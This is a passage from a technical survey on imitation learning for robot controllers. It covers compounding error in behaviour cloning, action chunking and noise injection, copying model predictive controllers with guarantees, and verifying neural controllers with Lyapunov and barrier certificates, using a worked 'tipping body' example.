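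For the copy to fail, something must still push x₁ away from zero. Half of the demonstrations therefore start in another region, where the expert must cancel a curved function that a finite number of samples cannot fully determine. The expert brings x₁ exactly to zero and keeps it there, so these recordings also contain no information about *a*. The copy leaves x₁ slightly off zero, and this error then grows.

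The argument depends on the learner having no model of the robot's dynamics. An algorithm that knew the dynamics could consider only policies that stabilise the real robot, although the search might be slow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost of using such a policy is at most a constant times the training error, however long the task. Even a rough model would be enough to tell this pair of systems apart, since nudging x₁ once shows whether its sign flips at the next step. The theorem is therefore a limit on learning from demonstrations alone. It matters more when the teacher is a human handling unfamiliar objects than when it is an MPC, which comes with a model.

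The problem is worse for robots that fall over without control. For these, the same paper proves a lower bound that grows as 2^H until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The bound applies to every kind of policy, including random ones and ones with memory. The number of state variables the construction needs grows slowly with task length, and 37 are enough for 50 steps.

### Escaping the theorem

If the robot is stable by itself, dropping any one of the restrictions on simple policies defeats the construction. A one-dimensional version shows how. Let x(k+1) = ±1.2x(k) + u(k), where the sign is fixed but unknown. No single slope works for both signs, but several less orderly policies do:

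- A policy that depends on time can command −1.2x at one step and +1.2x at the next. One of the two brings x exactly to zero.
- A policy with memory can work out the sign from the previous step, which is a simple form of adaptive control.
- A random policy can toss a coin between the two commands. Each toss has an even chance of ending the problem, and each failure multiplies x by 2.4. Large errors become possible but very rare.
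- A non-smooth policy can divide the possible sizes of x into bands and alternate the command from band to band. After at most two failures, x reaches a band with the right command.

These tricks rely on exact cancellation, which is impossible on a real robot. But they may explain why two popular techniques help even when the expert has only one way of doing the task. A diffusion policy turns random noise into a command by repeated refinement, so its randomness can vary with the state. With action chunking, the policy outputs several commands at once and the robot executes them without observing the state again, so the command depends on an earlier state. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation very preliminary.

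Ordinary behaviour cloning also has limited compounding error if the expert's states are spread smoothly in all directions, the expert stabilises the robot, and both the expert's policy and the copy are smooth. This holds even for a robot that is unstable without control. With that spread, a copy whose actions change with the state at the wrong rate can't have a small average error. An engineer can inspect the spread of a few joint angles but would struggle to do so for everything that affects a camera image. A skilled expert also tends to narrow the spread by correcting deviations.

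Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable version of their hard system with four state variables. They trained policies on 8,192 recordings and ran them for up to 32 steps. During behaviour cloning, the error on held-out expert data fell while the error when the policy controlled the system rose. Diffusion policies did better, and chunking improved them further. But constant zero commands, or random noise, eventually produced smaller errors than every learned policy. Their errors were larger at first but stopped growing because the system settles by itself. The system was built to be difficult, and a robot that does nothing would fail most tasks. Still, someone who selects a training checkpoint by validation error alone could pick the worst one.

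### Chunks and noise

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that two common practices can prevent errors from growing exponentially, each under different conditions.

The first is action chunking, in which the robot executes a series of commands without feedback. This can help because feedback from a bad copy can be worse than none, although control engineers usually distrust running without it. During a chunk, the robot's own stability shrinks deviations, and the policy has fewer chances to amplify them. If two instances of system A start in different states and receive the same 30 commands, the distance between them shrinks to at most 6 per cent of its initial value. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with long enough chunks, the error in use is at most a constant times the training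 error, however long the task is. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the constants that describe the robot's stability and the policy's slope.

This requires a robot that is stable without the policy. Many robot arms nearly meet this condition, because the policy outputs target positions and a fast conventional controller tracks them. An engineer can test an arm by sending it the same commands from slightly different starting positions and checking that the motions converge, although the test doesn't cover objects the arm might knock over, such as a cup. The tipping body fails the test because its deviations grow without feedback.

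The experiments fit this account. On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, imitation policies succeeded much more often when the robot executed somewhat longer chunks. Predicting long sequences but executing only the first command did not bring the same benefit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a tracking controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

The theorem's second assumption is that each chunk is the output of a policy that stabilises some imagined model of the robot, which need not be accurate. This assumption is harder to check because a network trained on chunks contains no explicit model to examine. Zhang and colleagues list this among their limitations.

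The other practice changes the data and also works for robots that are unstable without control. While the expert drives, a computer adds random noise to the commands sent to the motors but records the commands the expert intended. In the running example, noise of up to 0.2 cm spreads the lean over a range about twenty times as wide. With the same number of pairs, 150, the standard error of the slope falls from 0.6 to 0.03.

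Zhang and colleagues prove that the policy's error when deployed, measured as a sum of squares over T steps, is at most a constant times T/σ² times the training error, where σ is the size of the noise. The training data must mix noisy and clean demonstrations. The noise does not have to reach every state, because policy errors enter through the motors, as the noise does, so the directions in which errors grow fastest also receive the most data. On HalfCheetah, this single round of data collection performed about as well as DAgger. Recording the noisy commands as if the expert had chosen them ruined the result.

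The proof assumes that the expert recovers from small pushes, which an engineer can test by pushing the robot. It also assumes that the dynamics and the expert are smooth. The dynamics stop being smooth when a hand touches an object, and an MPC expert stops being smooth when it reaches a constraint. In practice, safety limits the size of the noise, and Zhang and colleagues caution that random noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous tasks.

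### Using the expert's slope

If the expert is a program, an engineer can compute how its command changes with the state, which is the 
derivative of its policy. Taylor series imitation learning, or TaSIL, penalises differences between the derivatives of the expert and learned policies as well as between their commands. At x = 0, the rules −0.7x and −0.1x both give a command of 0, but their derivatives differ by 0.6.

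The running example also shows how the proof works. Under the expert, an extra input of size d moves the lean by at most 2d in the long run. Suppose the copy's command is off by at most e along the expert's path, and its slope is off by s. If g is the largest gap between the two trajectories, the copy's command is off by at most e + sg on its own path. Treating that error as an extra input to the expert's loop gives

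g ≤ 2(e + sg), and therefore g ≤ 2e/(1 − 2s)

as long as s is below 0.5. A small training error then guarantees a small gap for any length of task. The copy with slope −0.1 has s = 0.6, so the guarantee does not apply.

For curved policies, Pfrommer and colleagues relate the number of derivatives a learner must match to the expert's robustness. If the effect of a disturbance shrinks faster than the disturbance as both approach zero, matching the commands is enough. If the effect shrinks in proportion, as in the example, the first derivative must match too, and less robust experts require higher derivatives. In their experiments on simulated walking and running robots, with experts trained by RL, behaviour cloning with first derivatives performed nearly as well as, or better than, standard DAgger in every environment.

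If the expert is a neural network, an engineer can compute its derivatives exactly or estimate them by querying it at neighbouring states, but neither is possible with a human demonstrator. TaSIL also does not address changes that the policy did not cause, such as a new payload. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) extends TaSIL to add safety and robustness to distribution shifts.

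Tu, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning*, also link robustness to data. They show that how fast the number of demonstrations must grow with task length depends on how strongly trajectories converge under the expert. For one class of systems, the number grows more slowly than the task length. But the algorithms they analyse, versions of behaviour cloning and DAgger, constrain the learned policy to be as stable as the expert. Pfrommer and colleagues object that such constraints are difficult to enforce, and that Tu and colleagues' implementation resorted to heuristics. An engineer with a good model could check the stability of the finished control loop, but without one, assuming that the learned policy meets the constraint comes close to assuming the desired result.

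### Human demonstrations with more than one solution

People add a complication that none of these smooth experts has. Some demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a policy that averages their commands drives into it. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, handle this by letting a generative model, such as a diffusion model, choose the route, while simple feedback laws keep the robot on it. Instead of a bare command, the model outputs a short sequence of laws of the form

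u = ū + K(x − x̄)

where ū and x̄ come from a demonstration and K steers the robot back towards it. Tube MPC uses feedback of the same form. To find K, an engineer linearises a model of the robot around each demonstration and solves a Riccati equation. The demonstrator then doesn't need to show any recoveries.

The method adds noise to the observed states during training and adds the same noise when the robot runs, so the probability of going left or right changes gradually between neighbouring states. If the feedback laws stabilise the robot around every demonstration and the generative model is accurate, the robot's states at each moment follow nearly the same distribution as the demonstrators', and the error grows at most linearly with the horizon. In a simulated planar quadrotor, one demonstration with feedback gains gave better results than ten without them.

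The stability of the feedback laws is among the easier assumptions to check if a smooth model exists. Block and colleagues say that contact remains an open challenge, so their theory leaves out much of what robot hands do. It also requires observations that determine the state, which is hard to confirm for a camera that may not see behind an object. The guarantee is about how closely the policy resembles the demonstrators, so the policy will also reproduce their mistakes.

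### Copying a correlate of the action

A policy can also fit the data well by using the wrong input. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem causal confusion in 2019. In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that is given images of both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking very well, but when the network drives the car, it may never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins. The network would drive better with the dashboard removed from the images, even though it would have less information.

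The same error can occur with the tipping body if the policy also receives the previous command as an input. Apart from the disturbance, the expert halves the lean at every step, so its commands halve too. The rule "repeat half of the last command" therefore fits the recordings with a typical error of 0.004 cm, which is as accurate as the copy with slope −0.1. But the rule does not depend on the lean, so when it controls the body, its commands shrink toward zero and the body falls as if it had no controller.

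More recordings of the same kind help only if they include cases where the correlate doesn't match the cause. Motor noise can produce such cases because it changes the lean without changing the recorded command. With noise of up to 0.2 cm, the typical error of the half-the-last-command rule rises to about 0.08 cm, which is larger than the recording error. DAgger can also produce such cases, because the expert would tell the car to brake while the light is still off.

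Engineers can also remove the suspicious input if they can identify it. But past commands and images are hard to give up, because a policy that works from images needs them to estimate velocities, and a policy that uses memory to avoid the failure in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction needs this kind of history too.

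## Can a learned controller inherit the guarantees of the controller it copies?

Many of these difficulties ease when the expert is an MPC. An MPC already includes a model of the robot, which the designer can use to rule out policies that would fail on that model. A program can compute the expert's command at any state, including states the expert would never let the robot reach. The network also doesn't need past commands, because an MPC that measures the full state needs only the current state. Control engineers call such a copy approximate MPC and usually want it for its speed. The question is then how much of the MPC's proof still applies to the copy.

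### Copying error as a disturbance

The network's command always equals the expert's command plus some error e, so the robot moves exactly as it would under the expert with a disturbance e added at the input. If the expert is proven to keep the robot safe under every input disturbance up to a certain size, and the network's error never exceeds that size, that proof also applies to the network. The designer has to build this tolerance into the expert and show that the network's error stays within it.

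Suppose the expert for the tipping body is the LQR rule u = −0.794x, disturbances never exceed 0.1 cm, and we want the lean to stay within 1 cm. Under the copy,

x(k+1) = 0.406x(k) + w(k) + e(k)

If the lean is at most 1 cm and the copying error is e, the next lean is at most 0.406 + 0.1 + |e| cm, which is below 1 cm as long as |e| is below 0.494 cm. The lean therefore stays within 1 cm for any copying error up to 0.49 cm, even if the error changes at every step and always pushes the wrong way. This tolerance is large compared with the expert's own commands, which never exceed 0.794 cm in this region. If the network's command goes beyond the robot's 1 cm limit, cutting it back to the limit brings it closer to the expert's.

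The error has to stay below 0.49 cm at every state in the region, and a small average error on the states the expert visited doesn't guarantee that. The copy with slope −0.1 looked accurate because its recordings covered only leans of up to 0.02 cm. At a lean of 1 cm, its command differs from the LQR command by 0.69 cm, so it fails.

Staying inside is also a fairly weak guarantee, because with an error of 0.49 cm the body may rock by almost 1 cm forever. The long-run deviation is at most (0.1 + |e|)/0.594 cm for an error of e cm. An error of 0.05 cm therefore allows a deviation of up to 0.25 cm, compared with 0.17 cm for the expert.

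A larger region leaves less room for error. Let the expert follow the LQR rule until it reaches the 1 cm limit and apply the full correction beyond that. At the edge r of the region, the body stays inside if 1.2r − 1 + 0.1 + |e| ≤ r, which gives

r ≤ 4.5 − 5|e|

Each millimetre of copying error reduces the guaranteed range by half a centimetre. A designer who allows for the full 0.49 cm of error can guarantee recovery only from leans of up to 2.05 cm, less than half of what the robot can physically manage.

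### Testing the error on random runs

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, turned this idea into a procedure and tested it on a simulated chemical reactor. Their robust MPC tightens its constraints a little more at each step of the plan, so that input errors of up to 0.0051, about a quarter of a per cent of the input's range, cannot cause it to violate them. An older way of tightening the constraints would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on the same reactor, which no training procedure could achieve.

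One way to copy a model predictive controller (MPC) is to compute its command on a fine grid of states and train a small network on the results. The network's largest error between grid points is then unknown, so the network is tested by letting it control the model from random starting states and comparing its command with the MPC's at every state along the way. A run passes if the error stays within the tolerance until the state reaches the terminal set. A run that fails may still be safe, because the tolerance is set for the worst case.

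Hoeffding's inequality turns the pass rate into a guarantee. For n independent runs, the probability that the observed pass rate differs from the true one by t or more is at most

2·exp(−2nt²)

With n = 34,980, this probability is 1 per cent when t is 0.0087. The observed pass rate was 99.87 per cent, so about 45 runs failed. Subtracting t leaves 99 per cent. Hertneck and colleagues can therefore state, with 99 per cent confidence, that at least 99 per cent of starts from the same distribution lead to stable runs that respect the constraints. The confidence level accounts for the chance that the validation sample was unusually favourable, while the second figure is a lower bound on the probability that a run from a new start will succeed.

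The number of runs does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network, which makes the method attractive. But even if every run passed, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 26,500 of them for this claim. The claim also leaves up to one start in a hundred with no guarantee, and it holds only if the robot's starting states follow the distribution used in the test, which here is uniform. The inequality also requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance, but the procedure lets the designer add runs after a failed validation and test again, or retrain and start over. A designer who makes several attempts should correct for them.

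Once the state reaches the terminal set, a simple local controller can take over from the network, which removes the rocking caused by copying error. In the running example, a copy with an error of 0.49 cm brings the body into the LQR rule's terminal set from any start safely inside 2.05 cm. The exact LQR rule then holds the body within 0.17 cm.

*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) applies the approach to a robot arm, where the model is never exact. It divides the total tolerance between model mismatch and copying error, so a larger mismatch leaves less room for copying error. For example, if the tipping body's motors may be 10 per cent stronger or weaker than the model assumes, a command of up to 1 cm can be off by 0.1 cm, which leaves 0.39 cm for the network's error.

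### Proving the error bound from slopes

A designer can replace the random test with a calculation if neither the expert nor the network changes its command too abruptly. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between them. Suppose the expert has constant L₁ and the network L₂, the two agree to within ε₀ at every training state, and every state in the region lies within a distance δ of some training state. Moving to that training state changes the expert's command by at most L₁δ and the network's by at most L₂δ, so at the original state

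|e| ≤ ε₀ + (L₁ + L₂)δ

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* bases its procedure on this inequality. The designer chooses the error the MPC should tolerate, solves for δ, and fills the region with training states at that spacing.

For the tipping body, the LQR rule has L₁ = 0.794. If the designer caps the network's slope at 1 and trains it to within 0.01 cm, δ can be as large as 0.48/1.794 = 0.27 cm, so four training states, at leans of ±0.25 and ±0.75 cm, cover the whole region. Although 150 recordings of an expert at work were not enough to learn a safe slope in the previous section, four exact LQR outputs at well-chosen states are enough here because the designer knows the model and limits the slopes in advance.

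The cap on the network's slope is easy to enforce. Each layer stretches the difference between two inputs by at most a factor that a program can compute from the layer's weights, and the product of these factors bounds the slope of the whole network. During training, the program scales the weights down whenever the product exceeds the cap. The product often overstates the true slope, so the network may end up smoother than necessary. A cap below 0.2 would make the controller fail, because no policy with a slope that small can stabilise the tipping body. Smoothness alone does not provide a guarantee either, because the policy u = 0 is as smooth as possible and still lets the body fall over.

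The guarantee is weakest where it depends on the expert's slope. In the paper's reactor example, a program estimated the slope from small differences at 10,000 states and found a maximum of 3.15, but the true maximum could be higher because the program may have missed a steeper spot. An MPC's command can also follow a different formula once a different constraint becomes active. The theorem therefore requires the nearby training state to lie in the same smooth piece of the expert's policy as the current state, and dense sampling alone does not ensure this. If random noise acts on the system, the guarantee holds with probability one, because the state almost never lands exactly on an irregular point. The theorem needs no statistical test, but applying it still relies partly on sampled estimates.

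### Checking each plan before using it

*Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (Hose, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that doesn't require a bound on the network's error. The network outputs a plan of future inputs instead of a single command. At each step, the computer simulates this plan on the model and checks that it respects every constraint and ends in the terminal set. It also keeps the previous plan, shifted by one step and extended by the terminal controller. If the new plan fails the check or does worse on the control objective than the old one, the robot continues with the old one.

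The shifted-plan argument for MPC then applies unchanged, as long as a safe plan exists at the start, for instance because the robot begins at rest. The guarantee holds with certainty for any network, however poor. With a useless network, the robot would keep following its first plan.

On a simulated quadcopter flying near a wall, the network respected the constraints in 84.8 per cent of runs on its own and in every run with the check. In one run without the check, the network's plans were safe for the first 0.6 seconds, but the quadcopter then flew into the wall. With the check, the controller rejected three of the network's plans, used the stored one instead, and turned the quadcopter away in time. Over all runs, the quadcopter used a stored plan at about 8 per cent of steps. On a simulated reactor the figure was 49 per cent, nearly always because the stored plan scored better on the control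 objective and hardly ever because the new one was unsafe.

The certainty depends on an exact model. A stored plan is a list of commands that the robot carries out without feedback, and the algorithm does not recheck it from the newly measured state. As the tube example showed, the tipping body can be 2.6 cm from such a plan after ten steps. Hose and colleagues train the network on a robust MPC and prove that the check accepts every plan if the network copies that MPC closely enough, but they use the MPC's robustness to absorb copying error and leave model mismatch to future work.

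### Training on consequences

All these methods work better with a more accurate network, but the usual squared-error loss can be a poor way to train one. An MPC may pass an obstacle on either side, depending on where its solver starts searching, and the network then learns the average of the two commands. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the best commands at state x are x and −x. Behaviour cloning learns to output 0, and is no better with 10,000 samples than with 50.

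Their remedy uses the fact that the lowest achievable cost V is unique even when the best command is not. They first train one network to predict V, and then train the policy to minimise the cost of its own command plus the predicted V of the state it leads to. The policy can settle on either good command, and averaging them no longer lowers the loss. For the tipping body under LQR, this loss favours the same policy as squared error, because a command that is off by e costs exactly 2.95e² more than the best one, which is the squared error times a constant. The two losses differ when the problem has constraints or several solutions.

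Milios and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples grows, the policy converges with probability one to a command that is optimal for the predicted cost. For finite data they prove input-to-state stability, with deviations bounded in terms of the errors in the predicted cost and in the policy's training. This second result assumes that the policy always keeps the state inside the region where the MPC has a solution.

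In a simulation of a robot steering round a circular obstacle, the policy trained with the new loss entered the obstacle at 108 of 50,000 steps, compared with 861 for ordinary behaviour cloning, although some starts made a collision unavoidable. This is good evidence for the loss, but it does not really illustrate the convergence theorem, which requires an optimal policy that varies continuously with the state. Here the best heading jumps when the robot is directly in line with the centre of the obstacle. The largest error in the predicted cost was around 70 per cent, so the stability bound guarantees little in this example.

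In *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calculate exactly how much a mistake by the network raises the MPC's objective. They fix the network's steering command as the first move and have the MPC replan the rest. This slows training but needs no predicted V. They tested several policies on a small real vehicle at 0.15 metres per second. The policy that copied the MPC's steering most closely was off by 1.8 degrees on average and strayed 4.7 cm from the path (root mean square). A policy trained with the combined loss was off by 2.3 degrees but strayed only 3.9 cm, slightly less than the MPC itself.

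Vu and colleagues conclude that accurate copying and good driving are different, which seems right. But the closest copy, which was not the best driver, also had the lowest extra cost by their own exact measure, so that measure did not predict the best driver either. They also give every policy a Lyapunov certificate, even the one from plain behaviour cloning that tracked worst. The certificate applies to a linear model without steering limits and treats the network as a function of four tracking variables, whereas the network on the vehicle receives eight inputs, including the curvature of the road ahead.

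A predicted cost can also show where the network needs more data. De Baecke and colleagues train their pendulum network to predict the time remaining until the pendulum is upright. On a good run, this prediction should fall by one time step at every step, much as a Lyapunov function should fall. Where it stalls or jumps, the program queries the MPC for new demonstrations. This method reached the same failure rate as DAgger with less than half the data and about a third of the training time. The method does not prove stability, since the network predicts its own progress, but the resulting controller swung up a real pendulum in five recorded runs.

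### The price in data and caution

The table compares the simulated examples. Times are averages per command.

| Work | System | Training samples | Online optimisation | Network | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hertneck and colleagues | Reactor, 2 states | 1.6 million | 710 ms | 3 ms | 99% of starts, with 99% confidence |
| *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* | Reactor, 4 states | 6.4 million | 21 ms | 0.59 ms | Probability one, if the slope bounds and coverage conditions hold |
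| The same | Drone moving vertically, 2 states | 1.2 million | 42 ms | 0.52 ms | The same |
| Hose and colleagues | Quadcopter, 10 states | 9.6 million | 1,592 ms | 0.21 ms, including the check | Certain, if the model is exact |
| Milios and colleagues | Robot in a plane, 2 states | 3,262 | 2.5 ms, minimising the learned cost | 0.004 ms | Stability up to the size of the training errors |

The speed gains range from about 35 times to several thousand, but part of the difference comes from the solvers. Hose and colleagues did not start their solver from an earlier solution, which would normally save time. But even one iteration took 2.4 milliseconds, and one iteration may not produce a safe plan.

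Preparing a learned controller takes much of the computation that it saves when running. Hertneck and colleagues' controller for a two-state reactor took about 500 hours to prepare on a four-core computer. For the quadcopter, computing the MPC's answers took 4,100 processor-core hours, and training took 37 hours on a graphics processor.

The slope method scales worst, because the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of states. The four-state reactor needed roughly 50 values per state variable, and adding two more variables at the same spacing would bring the total to about 16 billion samples. Hose and colleagues could handle ten states because their check requires no error bound over the whole region. Their network produced an acceptable plan from only 72 per cent of test states, which is too low for a method that depends on the network alone.

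Most of the performance loss comes from the cautious expert rather than the copying. Hertneck and colleagues found their network's trajectories virtually indistinguishable from those of the MPC. In the drone example, the MPC allows for thrust errors of 3 newtons on a range from −30 to 30. It assumes no feedback to shrink the resulting deviations, so they accumulate over its 30-step plan. By the end of the plan, the tightened constraints have removed 31 per cent of the permitted altitude range and 37 per cent of the velocity range.

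Much of this caution turned out to be unnecessary. The drone network's largest error in 100 test runs was 1.35 newtons, and the four-state reactor network's was 58 times smaller than its allowance. However, smaller allowances require denser samples. Halving the reactor network's allowance, with the other settings unchanged, would require training states 2.7 times closer together, or about 50 times as many.

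Schoellig and colleagues note that despite great theoretical effort, approximate MPC has reached only a few hardware applications, such as power electronics, robots and production-grade control units for cars. The copy also inherits the assumptions of the original. If the robot stands with half of each foot over the edge of a step, it will fall under a perfect copy of the MPC just as it would under the MPC itself.

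### Why the method does not extend to human experts

The tipping-body calculation started from the factor 0.406, which came from a model and a known feedback rule. When a person drives a robot nobody has modelled, engineers have neither, so they cannot calculate how large an error the robot would survive. They can push the robot while the person drives and see whether it recovers, but this shows only how it responds to those pushes. They also cannot redesign a person to tolerate a chosen error, the way Hertneck and colleagues redesigned their MPC.

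Measuring the copying error is just as difficult. The validation runs and the grids of training states both need the expert's exact command at states the designer chooses. At one command per second, a person would need more than 18 days without a break to give 1.6 million precise motor commands, each for a situation the robot is not in. The same person may also respond differently to the same state on two occasions, in which case there is no single function to copy and no slope to bound.

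Covering the possible inputs with samples is harder when the inputs are camera images. Four samples can cover leans between −1 and 1 cm, but nobody knows how to cover all the images a camera might capture in a kitchen, or what distance between two images would matter for control.

A designer can still divide the work, for example by having a policy learned from people choose where the hand should go and an MPC, or a copy with a guarantee, move the arm there within its limits. The proof then covers the arm's motion but not whether the choice of target was right.

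## Can a trained neural controller be proved stable or safe?

A policy copied from a person has no built-in tolerance for error, but once trained it is a fixed formula. An engineer with a model of the robot can therefore analyse the closed loop of network and model without asking what the expert would have done. The proof works the same way whether the network learned by imitation or by RL. The calculation is too large to do by hand, so engineers use programs called neural network verifiers.

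### Bounding a network over a whole region

A verifier takes a box of states and computes bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the box. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound after each operation in the network.

The rule u = −0.8x is a good test because the right answer is obvious: without disturbances, the next lean of the tipping body is 0.4x, so the body always moves towards upright. A common building block of networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two of these units reproduce the rule exactly:

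u = −0.8·ReLU(x) + 0.8·ReLU(−x)

If x is between 0.5 and 1 cm, the first unit outputs between 0.5 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so u lies between −0.8 and −0.4. The term 1.2x lies between 0.6 and 1.2. Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a range of −0.2 to 0.8 cm for the next lean. To prove that every lean in the box shrinks, the verifier needs an upper limit below 0.5, the smallest lean in the box. The computed limit is 0.8, so the proof fails, although the true next lean is never above 0.4.

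The bound is loose because it combines the growth of a 1 cm lean with the correction for a 0.5 cm lean, though a lean can't be both sizes at once. A smaller box reduces this mismatch. If the verifier splits the box at 0.74, the upper limit for the left piece is 1.2 × 0.74 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.488, which is below 0.5. For the right piece it is 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.608, which is below 0.74. Both pieces pass, which proves the claim for the whole box. In branch and bound, the verifier repeats this process, discarding each box it has proved and splitting the rest.

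A piece from a to b passes only if 1.2b − 0.8a is below a, which means b must be below 1.5a. Splitting at the midpoint, 0.75, just fails, so a program that always halves its pieces needs a third one. Pieces must also shrink in proportion to their distance from zero. Covering leans from 0.01 to 1 cm takes at least 12 pieces, and each further factor of ten takes five or six more, so no finite number of pieces reaches zero.

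### Keeping track of what depends on what

Better verifiers lose less information at each operation. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains one of the leading verifiers, which bounds the output above and below by linear functions of the state instead of by fixed numbers. Additions, multiplications by a constant, and ReLUs whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box then need no approximation. For x between 0.5 and 1 cm, this method finds without any splitting that the next lean is exactly 0.4x.

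Only a ReLU whose input can take either sign causes trouble. If the input z runs from a negative value l to a positive value h, the output is at most h(z − l)/(h − l), the straight line between its two end points, and at least αz for any α from 0 to 1. For leans from −1 to 1 cm, these two lines give

next lean ≤ 0.8(1 − α)x + 0.4

The limit is exactly 0.4 cm with α = 1, but with α = 0 it is 1.2 cm, which proves nothing. The program can search for the best α, hence the "alpha" in its name. Plain intervals would give 2 cm for the same box.

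Calculating such a bound takes about as much computation as one gradient step in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. The program usually starts by looking for a state that violates the condition, then tries to bound the whole region in one go, and splits the region only if both attempts are inconclusive. It ends with a proof or a counterexample, or with no answer if time runs out.

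The same bounds can also be applied over several steps, but their looseness accumulates. If the lean starts between 0.5 and 1 cm, plain intervals double in width at every step. After three steps, the interval runs from −1.95 to 2.05 cm, while the true lean is between 0.03 and 0.06 cm. Linear bounds delay this growth, but the growth is still a good reason to use certificates, which require bounds over only one step.

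### Checking a certificate

The verifier treats the controller, the robot model and the certificate as one function and computes bounds on its output. For stability, the certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which may be a neural network.

A verifier checks a whole box of states, and V seldom falls everywhere in a box. If we include the tipping body's 1 cm limit on corrections and take the box from −6 to 6 cm, a lean of 5.5 cm grows to 5.6 cm, so the condition fails even though the controller works for every lean below 5 cm. Li and colleagues therefore check only that, at every state in the box, either V falls and the next state is still in the box, or V is above some level ρ. With V = |x| and ρ = 4.9 cm, this weaker condition holds everywhere except at zero. The states where V is below ρ then form an invariant set from which the body returns to upright.

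V is zero at the equilibrium and stays zero, so a test for strict decrease must fail there. Allowing a small tolerance avoids this failure but weakens the guarantee. A code example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues uses a decrease of 10 per cent per step and a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which proves only that V ends up below about 10⁻⁵. For continuous-time systems, they exclude a small set around the equilibrium from the test and prove that every trajectory enters that set and stays there.

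Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use a separate argument for the region near the equilibrium that the verifier left out. A smooth loop is almost linear there. If the tipping body's current lean is x and its next lean differs from 0.4x by at most hx², the size of the next lean is at most 0.4|x| + hx², which is smaller than |x| as long as |x| is below 0.6/h. The proof is complete if the set that the verifier left out fits inside the region this argument covers. On a real robot the gap may not matter much. Disturbances of up to 0.1 cm can hold the body 0.17 cm from upright anyway, so leaving out a smaller region than that loses nothing.

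Safety is easier in this respect. A barrier certificate is a function B that is zero or negative at every permitted start, is positive at every unsafe state, and cannot turn from negative to positive in one step. If the lean must never exceed 1 cm, B = |x| − 1 works. By the linear bound, a lean of up to 1 cm is followed by one of at most 0.4 cm, or 0.5 cm with disturbances, so B stays negative. One box is enough, and zero needs no special treatment because B does not have to decrease. In continuous time, only the edge of the set where B is zero or negative needs checking, since a trajectory cannot leave the set without crossing it. The Segway certificate that Jimenez Rodriguez reports works this way.

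Contraction, a third property, means that any two trajectories of the loop approach each other. It suits a robot that must follow a changing path, because the planned path is itself a trajectory, so the robot converges to it. Under u = −0.8x, the gap between two leans shrinks to 0.4 times its size at each step. Nonlinear robots usually need a distance measure that varies with the state, called a metric, which a second network can learn.

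### Proofs that need no splitting

An older method replaces each network unit with a range of slopes and solves a single linear matrix inequality (LMI) that covers all states at once. It takes seconds, but the range can include controllers that do not work. A ReLU's output lies between zero and its input, so the method allows any slope from 0 to 1. For the two-unit controller, this includes the case where both units output zero. The tipping body then gets no correction and falls, so no certificate of this kind exists, even though the real controller is stable.

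*Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (Calafiore and El Ghaoui, 2026) includes an example with the same equation, 1.2x + u. Its units pass on half of a negative input instead of blocking it, so every slope is at least 0.5 and the controller can never switch off. The LMI then has a solution, and the proof covers every state, including those near zero. The proof also bounds the total cost at 1.30x², compared with a true value of 1.07x².

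They also prove that nonlinear control can be worth this effort. For a system whose state grows by a factor of 1.5 per step without correction, with corrections limited to 1 and random starting states between −1 and 1, every linear controller that respects the limit has an expected cost of at least 0.417. A small ReLU network achieves 0.361. However, this network is linear feedback cut off at the limit, which an engineer could have written down without training a network.

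### Training the controller and the certificate together

Researchers usually train the certificate alongside the controller, then check it with a verifier. The training program samples states and penalises each one where V fails to decrease. Random samples can miss a thin region of violations, so the program also searches for counterexamples by taking gradient steps towards states where the condition is most violated. It adds these to the training data and continues training. Once the search finds no more counterexamples, a verifier attempts the proof, and any counterexample it returns starts another round of training.

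Training can remove a counterexample by changing either the controller network or the certificate network V. With the poor copy u = −0.1x and V = x², a lean of 1 cm becomes 1.1 cm and V rises by 0.21. Training makes the slope steeper, and the violation disappears once the slope passes −0.2. In other cases the controller is fine and only V needs to change. Suppose x₁ becomes 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂. This system is stable, but it moves from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5), so x₁² + x₂² rises from 1 to 4.25. Changing the certificate to x₁² + 8x₂² removes the violation.

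Some requirements are easier to build into a controller's structure than to train. Hu and colleagues subtract each network's output at zero, so V and the command are exactly zero there, and pass the command through a bounded function so it cannot exceed the motor's limits.

Li and colleagues point out that training on counterexamples often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce networks that are hard to verify. The alternative is to put the verifier's bounds into the training loss. The loss then measures how far the proof is from succeeding, and training reshapes the network until the bounds are tight enough. They report that this produced a controller five times faster to verify for a quadrotor moving in a plane.

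### What the recent proofs cover

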